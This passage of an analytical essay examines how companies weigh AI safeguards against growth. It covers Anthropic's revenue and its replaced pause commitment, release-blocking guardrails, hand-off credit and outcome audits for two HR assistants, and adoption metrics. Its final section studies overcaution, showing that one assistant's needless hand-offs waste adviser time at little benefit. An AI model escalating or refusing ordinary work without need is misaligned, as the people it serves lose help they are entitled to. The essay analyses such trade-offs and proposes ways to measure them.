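Many other changes happened at the same time. Price cuts and discounts alone reduced revenue by about $600 million. If revenue were proportional to traffic, losing every request caught by the limits on AI development would have cost about $5 million. That method can't estimate the revenue lost to the retention rule, because a bank that never signs up produces no traffic to block. Anthropic also went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million, but it attributed this mainly to expensive short-term computing capacity.

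In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Fable's data retention as one reason for the weak quarter, along with several disappointing Opus models, an impressive rival from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip.

 

Model quality is the most likely main cause of the slowdown, because business customers can switch models quickly and growth slowed when Anthropic's models were comparatively weak. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

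Safety may have helped sales too. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing, since a model described as too dangerous to release sounds like a very good model. If they are right, customers are responding to the power the warnings imply, not to the safeguards. Investors did not insist on the strictest commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development under certain conditions with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month.

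Anthropic's success therefore shows that a company can keep some expensive safeguards and still grow very fast when its models are good. It doesn't show that the safeguards caused the growth, or that a weaker company could afford them. Anthropic is introducing its new data storage in phases, so it could learn more by comparing spending by customers who got it early with spending by similar customers who were still waiting.

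### Guardrails that can stop a release

Where no regulator or demanding customer protects cautious systems, a buyer or developer can change what it measures, for instance by adding a guardrail metric. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good works similarly, though nobody outside the company has tested how often it blocks launches for this reason.

The burden of proof largely determines whether a guardrail works. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error, and a new version raises this to 1.5%. If the developer checks 2,000 answers from each version and blocks the new one only when the increase is statistically significant, it will miss the increase about six times in ten. A stricter rule requires the developer to show that the new version's error rate is no more than 0.2 percentage points higher. For a new version that is just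 as good as the old one to pass reliably, the developer has to check about 31,000 answers from each. The stricter rule catches far more bad releases, but the extra checking costs money.

A veto also fails if the person who holds it answers to the person who wants the launch. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers' models already pose. Sharma makes the sensible but untested recommendation that companies specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and that they record the reasons before release.

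### Credit for hand-offs and audits of outcomes

Another change is to stop treating every hand-off as a failure. Test designers can already reward a model for abstaining when it is unsure. Buyers can likewise reward necessary escalation by asking the staff who receive cases whether each one needed a person, then scoring a necessary hand-off as highly as a resolved conversation and a needless one lower. Staff whose jobs depend on hand-offs have a reason to call them necessary, so someone with no stake in the answer should review a sample.

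An audit of outcomes finds wrong answers that looked fine when they were given. The buyer waits a few months, reviews a random sample of closed cases and deducts the cost of any errors from its payment. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses a partial version of this, waiting 120 days before final payment.

Audits have better experimental support than most of these ideas, although the evidence comes from road building. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a trial in more than 600 Indonesian villages, where raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. The increase in audits also led officials to give more project jobs to their relatives, a form of favouritism that the audits were less likely to punish. An AI supplier could likewise become more careful about the errors auditors look for and less careful about others.

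### The two assistants rescored

The human-resources department with two assistants can try both changes. Each assistant has 10,000 conversations a month, of which the first hands over 1,000 and the second 3,000. Under Microsoft's formula, a resolved conversation is worth $7.20 and a hand-off is worth 70% of that, which left the first assistant $4,320 ahead.

An audit now adds some facts that the usage report lacks. The first assistant gets 100 of the 2,000 conversations that only it settles wrong, and each assistant gets 70 of the 7,000 that both settle wrong. An independent reviewer finds that 600 of the second assistant's extra hand-offs were necessary. The audit credits each necessary hand-off with the full $7.20. For each wrong answer, it removes the $7.20 credit and subtracts the cost of the error.

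| Metric | If an error costs $20 | If an error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's formula | First ahead by $4,320 | First ahead by $4,320 |
| With credit for necessary hand-offs | First ahead by $3,024 | First ahead by $3,024 |
| With an outcome audit | First ahead by $1,600 | Second ahead by $46,400 |
| With both | First ahead by $304 | Second ahead by $47,696 |

Credit for hand-offs alone can't put the second assistant ahead. Even if all 2,000 hand-offs had been necessary, the two assistants would only have tied, because the credit removes a penalty for caution without counting the harm that caution prevented. The audit counts that harm, but it changes the result only where errors cause serious harm.

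The table assumes that the audit finds every error, but a real audit would rely on a sample. If each error cost $500, checking 500 settled conversations from each assistant would let the department rank the assistants correctly about nine times in ten. At ten minutes per conversation and $72 an hour, the checking would cost $12,000, which is cheap when the right choice is worth over $46,000 a month. If each error cost $20, the audit would be a waste, since it would only confirm the choice the department was going to make anyway.

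### Sustained use and "adoption telemetry"

A buyer could also keep measuring use but require deeper use. Young's "adoption telemetry", proposed in August 2026, is meant to infer from usage logs how much a group of workers has changed the way it works. It has five stages: Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed. A group that stalls between two stages is supposed to get help suited to that point, instead of a general order to use the tool more.

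Young has good reason to want a better metric than active users. The paper cites an analysis of more than 120,000 workers, which found that 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next but only about 2% had it consistently embedded in their work. A manager could call the same rollout a success or a failure depending on which figure was the target.

Two features of the proposal would help cautious systems. A system must pass quality tests before anyone measures adoption, and the proposal scores teams, never individuals, so it could not single out an engineer who used AI sparingly on sensitive code. But it has no record yet. Young tested the software on invented populations, where it could distinguish a healthy group from five kinds of failing group. This shows that a computer can assign the stages, but not that the stages mean what their names suggest, and Young says the thresholds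 still need testing against real outcomes.

Measuring sustained use could also penalize a system that is meant to be narrow. Microsoft classes people as habitual users if they used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. Few employees have an HR question that often, and an assistant that refers the hardest ones to an adviser will seem even less a part of their work. Someone might then conclude that adoption has stalled and widen what the assistant is allowed to answer. Meanwhile, a team that has stopped checking its AI tool's output might score very well. Measures of depth are more informative than login counts, but they don't measure harm either.

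### Money for safety that doesn't depend on volume

The remaining change is to protect the review budget without changing the metric. If savings from automation fund review, every hand-off reduces the money available for it. A fixed allocation removes that conflict, for the same reason that Holmstrom and Milgrom's house owner is better off paying the contractor a fixed price.

A fixed review budget leaves reviewers short of time when their workload grows, so the budget should rise with the number of risky cases but be independent of revenue and usage targets. A minimum review time per case would make any shortage visible, because cases would wait in a queue instead of getting rushed approval.

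Sharma suggests a similar protection for releases: before approving a launch, the board should estimate what a 90-day delay would cost and set aside enough to survive it. Anthropic could probably afford such a delay. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, more than eight times its operating expenses for the quarter, and it could keep selling its other models while one was delayed. A long pause would be much harder because Anthropic has spending commitments of about $895 billion. A company that can afford a delay may also still choose not to delay. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier development by itself and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry.

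### The price of useless caution

All of these protections can preserve caution that helps nobody. A developer with ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would block about 40% of harmless releases. Some of those releases would have fixed errors in the version that stays in use.

In the HR department, the second assistant's 2,000 extra hand-offs take an adviser ten minutes each. That comes to 333 hours, or $24,000 a month, which Microsoft's formula leaves out. Suppose the 600 hand-offs that the reviewer called necessary prevent 80 of the 100 errors. Those 600 cost $7,200, or $90 per error prevented. The other 1,400 cost $16,800 and prevent 20 errors, or $840 per error prevented. If an error costs $500, the department should renew the second assistant and narrow its hand-off rule. If an error costs $20, even the necessary hand-offs cost more than they save.

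Caution can also make people less safe. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about five and a half times as many injury crashes over the same 270 million miles, so a regulator that had kept the cars off city streets until they were faultless would have caused many injuries. The comparison doesn't settle whether California was right about freeways, where Waymo has less experience and crashes happen at higher speeds.

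Organizations should therefore check periodically whether a safeguard is still justified, and the fairest way to do so is to relax it where a mistake can still be caught. The HR department could let the second assistant draft answers to a random tenth of the questions it now hands over, and have an adviser read each draft before it goes out. After a few months, the department would know which kinds of question the assistant gets right, and could stop sending those to a person.
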